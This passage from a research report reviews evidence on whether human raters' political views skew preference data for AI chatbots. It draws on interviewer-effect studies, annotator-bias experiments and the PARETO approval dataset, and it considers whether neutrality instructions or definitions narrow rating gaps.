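The correlation also can't detect a lean that all interviewers share, because it measures only how they differ from one another. This matters a great deal for preference data. If each of 20 raters chose the left-leaning answer 62% of the time, ρ would be about zero and the design effect about 1, but the dataset would still lean left.

### Studies of interviewers' own politics

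Most studies of interviewer effects don't record what the interviewers believe. A few do, because the survey organisation had its interviewers answer the same political questions as the public.

Lipps and Lutz (2010), in *How Answers on Political Attitudes are Shaped by Interviewers*, used a Swiss telephone panel from 2004 to 2008. The system connected respondents with whichever interviewer was free, so the pairing was effectively random. This is a major strength because interviewers who favoured joining the European Union could get more pro-European respondents only by chance. About 70% of interviewers completed their own questionnaire.

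On three of the four issues, respondents' answers leaned towards their interviewer's opinion. By Lipps and Lutz's counts, 48% of people whose interviewer favoured EU membership said they also favoured it, against 43% of those whose interviewer opposed it. Similarly, 43% of people whose interviewer wanted higher social spending said they wanted it too, against 36% of those whose interviewer wanted lower spending. The gap was about three percentage points on equal opportunities for foreigners, while answers on the environment versus economic growth had no consistent relationship to the interviewer's opinion. After the researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics, the effects on answers about the EU and foreigners were only just statistically significant. Interviewers as a whole accounted for 2.2% to 5.5% of the variation in answers.

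Lipps and Lutz found that experienced interviewers influenced respondents no less than less experienced ones did. They had expected experience to reduce this influence, since survey companies constantly train and monitor their staff. On two of the issues, better-educated respondents moved most towards their interviewer's opinion. Lipps and Lutz suggest that these respondents were better at working out what the interviewer thought, although interviewers rarely state their opinions outright.

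A Hungarian study, *Strong Impact of Interviewers on Respondents' Political Choice* (Németh and Luksander, 2018), found larger effects in a face-to-face political survey. It concluded that the interviewer affected people's stated party choice as much as where they lived did, and about as much as their demographic characteristics did. An earlier paper by Németh and Luksander in Hungarian, *A kérdezőbiztosok hatása a politikai közvélemény-kutatások eredményeire* (2013), describes a 2010 survey with 73 interviewers and about 6,600 respondents.

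Their measure, the median odds ratio, compares pairs of interviewers working in the same town. For each pair, it takes the odds that each interviewer's respondents choose a given party and divides the larger by the smaller, then finds the median across all pairs. A value of 1 would mean that interviewers made no difference. The median odds ratio was 1.50 for the right-wing party Fidesz and 1.94 for the Hungarian Socialist Party. At 1.94, someone with a 20% chance of naming the Socialists to one interviewer in a typical pair would have about a 33% chance of naming them to the other.

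Only part of this was related to the interviewers' own politics. Respondents had 0.65 times the odds of choosing Fidesz if their interviewer supported the Socialists rather than Fidesz. If half of respondents with a Fidesz interviewer chose Fidesz, about 39% of otherwise similar respondents with a Socialist interviewer would. Socialist interviewers also seemed to raise the odds of a Socialist answer by 84%, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Much of the difference between interviewers remained unexplained after Németh and Luksander accounted for interviewers' party, age, sex, education and income.

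By contrast, Stefkovics (2023) found only weak effects on substantive answers in a large Hungarian telephone survey that also asked interviewers for their party and ideology. But respondents were much more likely to leave these questions unanswered when their interviewers were reluctant to state their own politics. Németh and Luksander had similarly found that interviewers affected whether people named a party more than which party they named. If raters behave similarly, their politics could affect which comparisons they skip, where a company allows skipping, as well as which answers they choose.

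Healy and Malhotra (2014) found no effect of interviewers' party identification on the party that respondents said they supported.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the two Hungarian studies is that the 2010 interviews were face to face and the others were by telephone. People who meet an interviewer can guess at the interviewer's politics from clothes, age and facial expressions. The European Social Survey (2024) warns that people may report sensitive attitudes less truthfully face to face because they are more aware of the interviewer. This would explain why the effects were strong in 2010 and weak by telephone. It also fits the small Swiss effects, although these show that an interviewer's voice can be enough to affect answers.

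Another possible explanation is that interviewers in the 2010 survey were not randomly assigned to respondents. Some worked mainly in one area, and a Socialist interviewer in a Socialist district would record many Socialist answers without influencing anyone. Németh and Luksander were able to separate the interviewer's effect from the area's statistically because 80% of interviewers worked in more than one place and 40% of places had more than one interviewer, though random assignment would have separated them more convincingly.

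Interviewers also affect who agrees to talk. During the 2008 US presidential campaign, African-American telephone interviewers recorded more intended votes for Barack Obama than white interviewers did. This was mainly because the two groups persuaded different people to take part, not because respondents changed their answers to please them.

Interviewers may also cheat by filling in questionnaires themselves, and they may invent too many supporters of their own party. Németh and Luksander looked for signs of this by checking whether interviewers with unusual political results also had unusually few respondents who agreed to another visit. They found no general relationship, but the two interviewers with the most extreme results for the Socialists both had exceptionally low rates of agreement. The researchers recommended checking those two interviewers' work.

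Influence, recruitment and invention don't all apply to preference data, because raters don't recruit anyone and the texts they judge can't change to please them. The Swiss and Hungarian studies therefore can't provide an estimate of how much raters' politics affect their ratings, even where the effects on interviews are large. They do show that interviewers' opinions can affect the data they collect even when they are told to be neutral.

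### When interviewers do the scoring

After an interview, some surveys ask the interviewer to score how informed or intelligent the respondent seemed. This score is entirely the interviewer's own judgement. It is the closest survey research comes to rating AI answers.

Leal and Hess (1999), in *Survey Bias on the Front Porch*, examined three surveys in which interviewers rated how informed and intelligent respondents were. Interviewers tended to give lower ratings to people of lower socioeconomic status, even when they did equally well on factual questions about politics. The researchers also found some evidence that interviewers marked Black respondents down.

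A later study, *Biased interviewer assessments of respondent knowledge based on perceptions of skin tone*, examined race further using the 2012 American National Election Study. Interviewers rated each respondent's political information from 1 to 5. Before the election, white interviewers rated Black respondents 0.44 points lower than Black interviewers did, and after the election the gap was 0.67 points. The comparison controlled for respondents' education and their answers to factual political questions. By comparison, the gap between respondents who had not finished high school and those with advanced degrees was about half a point.

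The researchers then compared interviewers' and respondents' skin tones, both as rated by the interviewers. The darker a respondent was relative to the interviewer, the lower the score. Before the election, the predicted score differed by 0.37 points between the two ends of the range. After the election, the estimate was similar but less certain.

These results show that people can score the same quality differently when they have some objective information to go on and cannot change what they are scoring. There are three reasons to be cautious about applying them to raters. The election study did not assign interviewers at random. Its factual test may be an imperfect benchmark, since earlier research found that Black respondents answered fewer factual questions correctly when the interviewer was white. And we can't tell from a gap between two groups of interviewers which group was more accurate,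 just as we can't tell from a gap in ratings which raters judged an answer fairly.

Two other limits matter more. The studies measured bias related to class and race, not to party. The interviewers also had general training, but the election study gave them no specific instructions on how to score political information. Its scores show what can happen when trained interviewers make a loosely defined judgement, but not whether telling them to watch for bias would have changed the result.

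### What training and supervision achieved

The standard rules for interviewers come from a 1990 book by Fowler and Mangione, whose advice Németh and Luksander summarise. Interviewers should read every question word for word, follow up on unclear responses without suggesting an answer, and write down exactly what the person said. They should also stay neutral, which means revealing nothing about their own preferences and neither approving nor disapproving of what they hear.

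The four rules mattered to different degrees. Fowler and Mangione found that interviewers often misread questions, but that this did little harm. Giving people encouraging feedback, which breaks the neutrality rule, increased interviewer effects substantially. Recording answers selectively also contributed, but less than feedback did.

That finding supports the rule, but it doesn't show that teaching the rule works. Olson and colleagues found surprisingly little research on this. Survey organisations often decide how to train interviewers with little or no evidence of what works, and standard training had hardly changed since Fowler and Mangione's book. Many studies have tested whether training helps interviewers avoid refusals, but few have tested whether it improves the way they ask questions. "Standardised" interviewing also varies widely between organisations.

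West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, reviewed research on every stage of interviewers' work, from finding addresses to processing the data. They concluded that differences between interviewers are more likely on questions that are about attitudes, sensitive, ambiguous, complex or open-ended. Asking a rater to choose the better of two answers about immigration could have most of these features.

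Tighter procedures have had mixed results. In the nine telephone surveys, a computer system that guided interviewers through the questionnaire reduced interviewer effects only slightly. Olbrich found that audio recordings substantially reduced errors that were probably deliberate. A company could likewise use recordings to catch raters who ignore its instructions, but they wouldn't help with a rater who sincerely finds one answer clearer because of their politics.

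Training can also make judgements more uniform without making them more neutral. NORC's 1953 report describes a case in which training made ratings of applicants more uniform. If the trainers have a political lean, uniform ratings may reproduce it, and the intra-interviewer correlation will fall while the lean stays the same.

The main weakness of all this evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Nearly every modern survey trains its interviewers to be neutral, so researchers can measure the effects that remain but seldom the effects that training prevented. A ρ of 0.02 might be what is left of 0.10, or it might have been 0.02 all along. The survey record shows that neutrality instructions don't reliably eliminate interviewer effects. It can't show that they are useless. (Experiments that vary the instructions given to raters are better suited to that question.)

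### From interviewers to raters

An interviewer's politics can affect who agrees to take part in a survey, what people say and how the interviewer records or scores it. Only the last applies to a rater, because a chatbot's answer is the same whoever reads it. Rating therefore avoids some of the strongest influences on survey answers. In a 1946 study, for instance, interviewers' Jewish names or appearance, which no training could have hidden, changed how people answered questions about Jews, though not most other questions.

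Raters have more direct control over the result, however. When a Socialist interviewer asks about party choice, the respondent still has a preference of their own, and most people will state it whoever is asking. A rater has no respondent to supply the answer. If the rater prefers an answer because it gives more space to the costs of immigration, that preference goes straight into the data. Interviewer effects could therefore be smaller than the corresponding effects among raters. If ρ were 0.10 for political comparisons instead of 0.02, the 10,000 ratings from 20 raters would carry the information of only about 196 independent ones. (Nobody should treat 0.10 as an estimate.)

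Neutrality instructions also require different things of interviewers and raters. An interviewer can mostly comply by reading the script, showing no reaction and writing down the reply, all of which a supervisor can check from a recording. A rater has to judge which answer is better while keeping other opinions out of that judgement, and a supervisor can see only which answer the rater chose.

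## Who are the raters, and do their politics change their ratings?

How much raters' politics can affect preference data depends on who the raters are and how differently people on the left and right judge the same text. Companies publish very little about their raters. Researchers have measured many rating gaps, but mostly on tasks other than choosing between two chatbot answers.

### What is known about the pools

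OpenAI and Anthropic described some of their early raters but did not report the raters' politics. Nineteen of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors answered a voluntary survey, and the published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. In 2022 Anthropic published a similar survey of 115 people it had paid to provoke harmful answers from its models, and it also reported nothing about party or ideology.

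Companies now buy much of their feedback from specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, and from contractors in lower-wage countries. Outsiders can't tell from these hiring patterns which way the raters lean politically. A contractor in Manila may have firm political views that don't fit the American left-right scale, so findings about Democrats and Republicans may not apply. No major developer appears to publish the political make-up of its raters, and US government rules don't require it.

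The politics of workers on crowd platforms, websites where people sign up to do small paid tasks, are better documented because researchers who recruit there often ask about them. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which Anthropic also used for some of its early preference data. They screened applicants to get a politically diverse group, but the group was still 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

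Stray, Yang and colleagues (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026) had a similar problem on Prolific, another platform. Their pilot studies skewed liberal, so for the main study they aimed to recruit 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within a few days at $2.25 per person. To find enough conservatives, the researchers reopened the study to them alone and raised the pay to $3.00. A company that takes whoever signs up first will probably get a left-leaning pool, and a balanced one may cost more.

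The skew also appears outside American platforms. In *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) asked subscribers to Dutch newspapers to rate articles for bias. Among these raters, 47% described themselves as left and 19% as right. Sap and colleagues note that some creators of hate-speech datasets deliberately chose raters for their liberal views.

Even a survey of the raters may not reveal whose judgement the data contain. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues warn in *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) that crowd workers increasingly get their answers from chatbots, which tend to reproduce the same ideological position. A politically balanced pool could therefore still produce politically slanted ratings.

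### Judging whether something is offensive

Sap and colleagues asked 641 raters to score 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords but didn't insult any group. The researchers correlated each rater's average score for a set of posts with the rater's politics. A correlation of 0 means politics doesn't help predict the scores, while 1 or −1 means it predicts them perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that politics accounts for.

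Conservatives gave the anti-Black posts lower scores for offensiveness and racism. The correlations with conservatism were −0.37 and −0.44, so politics accounted for about 14% and 19% of the variation. Conservatives were stricter about swearing, with a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation. For African American English, the correlation between conservatism and racism scores was only 0.08 and not quite statistically significant.

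These were differences of degree. White raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.59 out of 5, and Black raters gave them 3.85, so most people in both groups probably found them at least somewhat offensive. The correlations also use averages over five posts, which smooth out some of the randomness in single ratings, so politics would account for less of the variation in a single rating.

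In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, six per post. Conservatives scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Raters' politics were no longer significantly associated with their scores for the anti-Black posts, though their beliefs about race still were. With fewer raters, this study was less likely to detect a gap, but its result is a reason not to treat 19% as typical.

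Specific beliefs predicted ratings better than political labels did. In the first study, raters' answers to a questionnaire about racist beliefs accounted for about 33% of the variation in racism scores for the anti-Black posts. People with the same political label can answer that questionnaire very differently, so a company that balances its rater pool by party may still leave it unbalanced on the beliefs that best predict ratings.

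Preference raters face similar questions when a company asks which of two answers is less harmful, or whether an answer denigrates a protected group. The results suggest that a conservative pool of raters might lead a reward model to penalise racial prejudice less and swearing more. But Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal perceptions and didn't define toxicity, which probably left more room for politics than a detailed rulebook would.

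### Reading what a text says

Raters' politics affect their ratings much less when they report a text's position than when they evaluate the text. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020), 398 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 2,050 statements from US news articles. Eight workers marked whether each statement agreed with, disagreed with, or was neutral toward the claim that climate change is a serious concern.

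Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to choose "agree". If other raters chose it for 38% of statements, Republicans would choose it for about 40%. The difference between women and men was almost as large, at 1.04 times. Raters gave all three labels to "The global warming debate is over", which either side could say.

Republicans were slightly more likely to see concern about the climate in the news, rather than reading their own doubts into it, perhaps because people who doubt a threat notice when a writer plays it up. Psychologists have found a related tendency, called the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against their side. This could be a problem for companies that tell raters to prefer the answer that favours no side. A conservative and a liberal might both try to follow that instruction but each choose an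 answer that tilts slightly their own way because it looks balanced to them.

What raters know about a text's source can also affect how they read it. Van der Velden and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which coders read sentences from Austrian election texts with different party labels attached. Coders were more likely to record the same sentence as favouring immigration if it carried a left-wing party's label, and as opposing immigration if it carried a populist right-wing party's label. Coders of any political persuasion could make this mistake, because it comes from expectations about parties, much like the expectations that worried NORC's researchers.

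### Explicit sentences, vague sentences and hidden parties

Van der Velden and colleagues tested how raters' own politics and party labels affect ratings in one experiment, with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and about 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. Each person read political statements on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, against or took no stance on each, or answered "don't know".

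The researchers randomly assigned some people to read an explicit sentence, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult." Others read a vague one, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which mentions the issue without proposing anything. The researchers also randomly varied whether the sentence named the party or replaced its name with "X". To measure ideological distance, they compared each person's own place on a left-right scale with the party's position.

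Raters nearly always identified the position in explicit sentences, and ideological distance made almost no difference. Its estimated effect was a negligible 0.002 in the Netherlands, and the American data showed no effect. The researchers also found no ideological bias when they used other measures of politics, including whether raters had voted for the party in the sentence.

Vague sentences were harder. Most people read a position into them, usually opposition. Ideological distance from the party had small effects that differed between the countries. Under a strict standard, which accepted only "no stance" as the right answer to a vague sentence, Dutch raters furthest from the party were right about 40% of the time, compared with 30% for those closest to it. Under a lenient standard, which accepted some inferences about a party's position, Americans far from the party did about five percentage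 points worse than those close to it.

The results for political knowledge also varied by country and standard. People who know a party's record can fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. This may help them understand politicians, but it may also make it harder for them to report only what is written.

Masking the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideology in either country, though that effect was already small. It did make raters more careful with vague sentences. On one measure, masking made a correct reading about 15 percentage points more likely. On another, the share of raters who saw a position that wasn't there fell only from 85% to 80%. For immigration, masking made this mistake more likely.

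Masking helps even less with preference data. A chatbot's answer isn't usually labeled with a party's name, and a company can easily hide which model wrote it. Raters respond mainly to the arguments and wording, which nobody can mask without removing what they are judging.

Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that a politically skewed team could still produce biased labels. Their results support this only weakly, but their task was narrow. It used eight sentences in each country and did not ask raters to judge whether a position was sensible, fair or well argued. A rater who correctly identifies an answer as an argument for less immigration may still give it a lower rating for taking that position.

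### When raters disagree about a comment

To decide whether a comment supports a group of people, raters must both read and evaluate it. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected YouTube comments on US cable news videos about LGBTQ subjects. They recruited 375 raters on Prolific, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. One rater from each group labelled each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant.

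The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Republicans and Democrats, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents. It was 0.45 between LGBTQ raters and other raters, so party divided raters slightly more than sexual orientation and gender identity did.

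Party was far from the only source of disagreement, since even Democrats and independents agreed only moderately. Only one Democrat rated each comment, so the study can't show how often two Democrats would disagree. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans comes from politics.

Some disagreement that looks political may arise because raters interpret the question differently. One comment mocked a brewer for going "woke". The Republican rater labelled it positive, and the Democrat and the independent labelled it negative. The Republican may have seen nothing hostile in the comment, or may have thought "positive" referred to its cheerful tone.

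*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of panel, with 201 raters, to label 2,000 YouTube comments about Covid-19 vaccines. The raters decided whose experience a comment described, whether that person had been vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about the vaccine. The three political groups used the labels in significantly different proportions only when deciding whose experience it was.

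Surprisingly, party affected answers to the driest of the three questions but not to the one about regret. However, agreement between the groups varied more on regret. The kappa was 0.50 between Democrats and independents but only 0.37 between Republicans and independents, while all three pairs of groups had kappas of 0.50 to 0.51 on whose experience a comment described. The groups found regret about equally often, but not always in the same comments.

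A company that checked only how often each group chose each label would miss this. Disagreements over individual comments can cancel out in the totals, as they may have in the two psychiatrists' diagnoses of British airmen. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could learn a political pattern if one group dominated the ratings for a certain kind of answer.

### Ratings of AI answers

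A dataset of AI ratings can reveal a rating gap only if it records raters' politics and has many people judge the same answers, and few public datasets do both. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. But as Stray and colleagues point out, its participants wrote their own prompts and did not state their positions on political issues. Community Alignment, another large dataset, has no political prompts.

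Stray and colleagues built the PARETO dataset to fill this gap. They chose 20 disputed US policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts. Five AI models wrote default answers. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 argue for each side and write a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

Each of the 7,434 Americans in the study stated a position on four of the issues and, for each issue, rated an AI answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives their average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). "Liberal" and "conservative" refer to people's positions on the given issue, not their party.

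| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

One-sided answers produced rating gaps of more than a quarter of the scale. The gap for the balanced answer was about 0.01, even though the raters disagreed just as strongly about the issues. The gaps for most default answers fell in between. A company's rating gap therefore depends partly on what its chatbot writes, and raters with strong political views may produce almost no gap if they find little to disagree with in the answers.

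The averages hide differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph, but some participants objected to hearing from the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

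Ratings also depended on what people were asked. When people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, their approval fell by less than 10% on average, and their ratings of fairness fell by no more than 2%. People can apparently prefer an answer that agrees with them while admitting that another is just as fair.

PARETO is the closest of these studies to the work of a preference rater, but it differs in ways that could make the gap look larger or smaller. People stated their position just before they read each answer, which may have made them more conscious of their side, and nobody told them to set their views aside. A company's raters would usually see a political prompt among many ordinary ones, with no reminder of what they believe.

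On the other hand, a scale can understate how often raters would choose an answer because of their politics. A conservative who always likes the conservative argument slightly more than the balanced answer would give the two similar approval scores, but would choose the conservative argument every time they appeared side by side. Real raters are less consistent, but the conservative argument had the highest approval among conservatives on 85% of issues, and the liberal argument had the highest among liberals on 70%. If a company's comparisons included answers like these, raters might often choose the partisan one even though they approved of both.

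Party labels would have hidden some of these differences. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were especially weakly related to the general left-right divide. A developer that records only raters' party could find a small gap between Democrats and Republicans on the death penalty and miss a larger one between people who support it and people who oppose it.

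### How much of the disagreement is political?

Raters disagree a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with party. The Dutch newspaper readers agreed only slightly about which articles were biased. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.18 even after Yeh and colleagues removed unreliable raters and articles. Yet the researchers saw no significant difference between political groups. Readers on the extreme right seemed to find fewer articles biased, but they made up just 0.14% of the sample. (The readers also chose which articles to rate and had little guidance, so this was not a clean test.)

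Expertise doesn't remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers about mental health. Their ratings of whether an answer kept appropriate boundaries had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, so differences between the answers accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Most of the rest came from the raters and from chance. The experts disagreed most over suicide and self-harm. A company that replaces crowd workers with professionals may get better-informed ratings but can't assume they will be uniform.

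Some raters may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart. If a liberal and a conservative disagree about an answer once, either might have chosen differently the next day. Researchers can check for this by showing raters the same item again.

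Repeating the ratings would not catch every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could give the same rating every time while judging something different from the others. If liberals and conservatives tended to understand the word differently, their ratings could differ even if nobody favoured a side.

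These influences are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Politics accounted for as much as 19% of the variation in ratings of Sap's deliberately provocative posts, about 3% for swearing, and almost none for the explicit Dutch and American sentences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts changed, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts verdicts rather than variation. Even a small political effect can make the finished dataset lean politically, because a preference that most raters share doesn't average out as random disagreement does.

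### Which comparisons are likely to split raters?

The studies fit a pattern that Sirotkina also describes in research on images, where people agree much more about what a picture contains than about what it means. If only one of two chatbot answers states the current minimum wage correctly, left-leaning and right-leaning raters should mostly choose the same answer. If both answers are accurate but one argues for raising the wage and the other against, the two groups are likely to differ widely in which they choose. Answers that mix facts with emphasis, like the two minimum-wage answers at the start of this report, probably fall somewhere in between.

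You can't tell which comparisons will divide people from their topic alone. In PARETO, balanced and one-sided answers to the same prompts produced very different gaps. Sirotkina found that some images divide people by party, while others divide them in other ways or hardly at all. A company would learn more by having people from each side judge a sample of its comparisons than by marking every prompt about immigration as political.

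Evidence on everyday prompts is thin. None of these studies compared how liberals and conservatives rate recipes, cover letters or computer code, and Stray and colleagues stripped most of the formatting from their answers so that it would not affect approval. The best clue is probably the finding that conservatives were somewhat more offended by swearwords in posts, even on subjects as apolitical as mosquito bites. People who valued tradition were more offended still. If raters react to a chatbot's jokes and casual language in the same way, a left-leaning pool could make its tone slightly coarser even on apolitical prompts.

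## Does telling raters to be neutral narrow the gap?

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a neutrality instruction to a random half of a pool of preference raters and then compares the ratings of left-wing and right-wing raters. In the closest experiments, researchers changed the definition people worked from, asked them to be fair, warned them about party labels or gave them a reason to be accurate. The results suggest that an instruction can narrow the gap on questions of fact. It probably does much less when a rater has to pick the better of two accurate answers.

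Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) studied this problem among crowd workers in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, three years before OpenAI described InstructGPT.

The missing experiment would need many ratings because it has to measure a change in a gap. Suppose 60% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters choose Answer A about the minimum wage, and the instruction halves this gap from 20 points to 10. If researchers collected 500 independent ratings from each side with the instruction and 500 from each side without it, their estimate of the change would have a margin of error of about nine points. They would fail to detect the effect in more than a third of such experiments.

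### Telling raters to judge only the text

A mild form of neutrality instruction asks raters to report what is in a text and leave out how they feel about it. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) describes a model trained on ratings from people told to estimate how positive or negative each text was, rather than their own emotional reaction. The model still gave systematically different scores depending on which politician a sentence named. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that raters scored texts mentioning a politician higher or lower according to their own politics.

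That looks like raters' politics leaking into a model, although this model detected emotion rather than scoring chatbot answers. The raters' answers to a political questionnaire gave that explanation some support but didn't settle it, and the researchers also considered a general dislike of the government as a possible cause. No other group of raters got a different instruction, so the bias might have been larger without this one.

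### Changing the definition

Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, did vary the instructions at random. They recruited 1,013 Americans through Prolific, with nearly equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and of women and men. Each person read about ten sentences on cloning or the minimum wage and decided which of them were arguments. What counted as an argument depended on which of four guidelines the person happened to get:

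- The opinion guideline asked for opinionated, claim-like statements, whether or not they took a side on the topic.
- The stance guideline asked for statements that clearly supported or contested something about the topic.
- The reasons guideline also required some evidence or reasoning.
- The evidence guideline was the strictest and required evidence.

Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how they labelled the sentences under the opinion guideline. They did under the other three, where conservatives accepted more sentences as arguments and conservative men accepted the most. None of these guidelines told raters to be neutral, so the wording of a task may widen or narrow a rating gap even if it doesn't mention raters' politics.

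The evidence shows only that the instructions may narrow the gap, because Jakobsen and colleagues tested for a gap under each guideline separately. A gap of about the same true size can be statistically significant under one guideline but not another. The differences could also reflect leniency more than partisanship, since someone with a loose idea of what counts as an argument will accept more sentences from both sides. Leniency matters less in preference data because a rater has to choose one answer over the other.

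The opinion guideline produced the smallest gap between the groups but not the most agreement. Under it, the groups accepted similar numbers of sentences but often different ones. Jakobsen and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the guidelines couldn't explain the overall pattern.

They also compared the new labels with those in the sentences' original dataset. Under three of the four guidelines, liberals' labels matched the originals best, and the researchers inferred that the original raters were probably liberal and mostly women. If they are right, raters' politics can affect a dataset even when the task is just to identify arguments.

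Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for bias. This task is closer to what companies want, since a company that tells raters to prefer the answer that favours no side is asking for a similar judgement. Each person read six articles and scored each from 1 to 6 for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, the researchers randomly gave people one of three definitions, in a short or a long version.

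The choice of definition mattered most for linguistic bias. Articles averaged 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, but 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest difference between two definitions was only 0.19 points. Raters' own politics seemed to matter even less. After accounting for the definitions, the researchers estimated that politics shifted scores by no more than 0.10 points in either direction for any of the four kinds of bias.

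Companies should worry about their definitions, but these results don't show that they can stop worrying about their raters' politics. If the 0.10 limit applies to each step of the eight-point scale on which people reported their politics, people at opposite ends could still differ by 0.7 points. The articles also came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals saw more bias in the right-wing articles and conservatives saw more in the left-wing ones, the two tendencies would largely cancel out in an average over all the articles, but not in preference data from a left-leaning pool of raters.

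Wessel and colleagues compared how much the definition affected ratings with how much the rater's politics did. To learn whether a definition narrows the gap, researchers would have to check whether it brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together.

People could reopen the definitions while they worked, and they did so much less often for political bias (6.5%) than for linguistic bias (21.3%). They also agreed with one another far more about political bias, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, against 0.17 for linguistic bias. People apparently come to the task with a fairly settled idea of what political bias is, which could help a company whose idea of neutrality matches the common one. If the company means something more unusual, such as OpenAI's 2023 rule that a requested argument for fossil fuels should come without qualifiers, raters may not check the wording often enough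 to notice.

### Adding more detail

Longer instructions don't seem to help much by themselves. In the same experiment, long and short definitions produced similar ratings for every kind of bias except linguistic bias, and agreement among raters was only slightly higher with the long ones (0.40 versus 0.35).

Wessel and colleagues review earlier studies with similar results. Ross and colleagues found in 2017 that giving people a definition of hate speech did not improve their agreement. In 2023 Parmar and colleagues found that guidelines with different amounts of detail produced significantly different labels, but more detail was not necessarily better. Spinde and colleagues reported in 2021 that agreement about media bias stayed low even with clear guidelines.

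Some detailed rulebooks could still help despite these results. The long definitions explained the same idea at greater length, with more examples, but deliberately left out difficult cases. A company's rulebook can settle those cases, for example by saying whether an answer about deportation falls under the exception for mass loss of life. Definitions also made the most difference for articles in the middle of the scale, at least for linguistic, gender and political bias, so a ruling would be most useful in borderline cases.

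How much a guideline changes ratings may depend on whether it lets raters use their own judgement. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished descriptive schemes, in which raters give their own view of whether a post is hateful, from prescriptive schemes, in which they apply somebody else's rule instead of their own view. According to Wessel and colleagues' summary of the work, the two schemes produced fundamentally different datasets from the same posts.

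Raters who are told only to "leave your politics out" must set aside part of their own judgement, as they would under a prescriptive scheme, but they aren't given a rule to use instead.

### AI raters and wording

Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and definitions to four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the definition of "political bias" moved the models' ratings by 0.37 to 0.76 points, and people's by 0.19. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so a developer could not have told from their output that a different definition would have given a different score.

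A neutrality instruction in an AI rater's prompt might therefore have more effect than the same instruction to a person, for better or worse. All four models are now well behind the best ones, though, and the effects varied a good deal between them. But ordinary task instructions don't stop AI raters from using political cues. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, used AI models to repeat the Austrian experiment in which coders read sentences under different party labels. The models got the same 200 statements and instructions as the human coders, according to *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier version of the work. The party labels influenced the models' ratings too. The human coders had shown the bias only with parties at the extremes.

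### Asking people to be fair

Psychologists have tested something much closer to a neutrality instruction, though not on raters. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published a study of how people weigh evidence on a subject they already have strong views about. In the part that Stafford (2017) describes in *How to overcome bias*, participants who were firmly for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier experiment of this design, people had rated the research that supported their side more highly and ended up with more extreme opinions, whichever way the evidence pointed.

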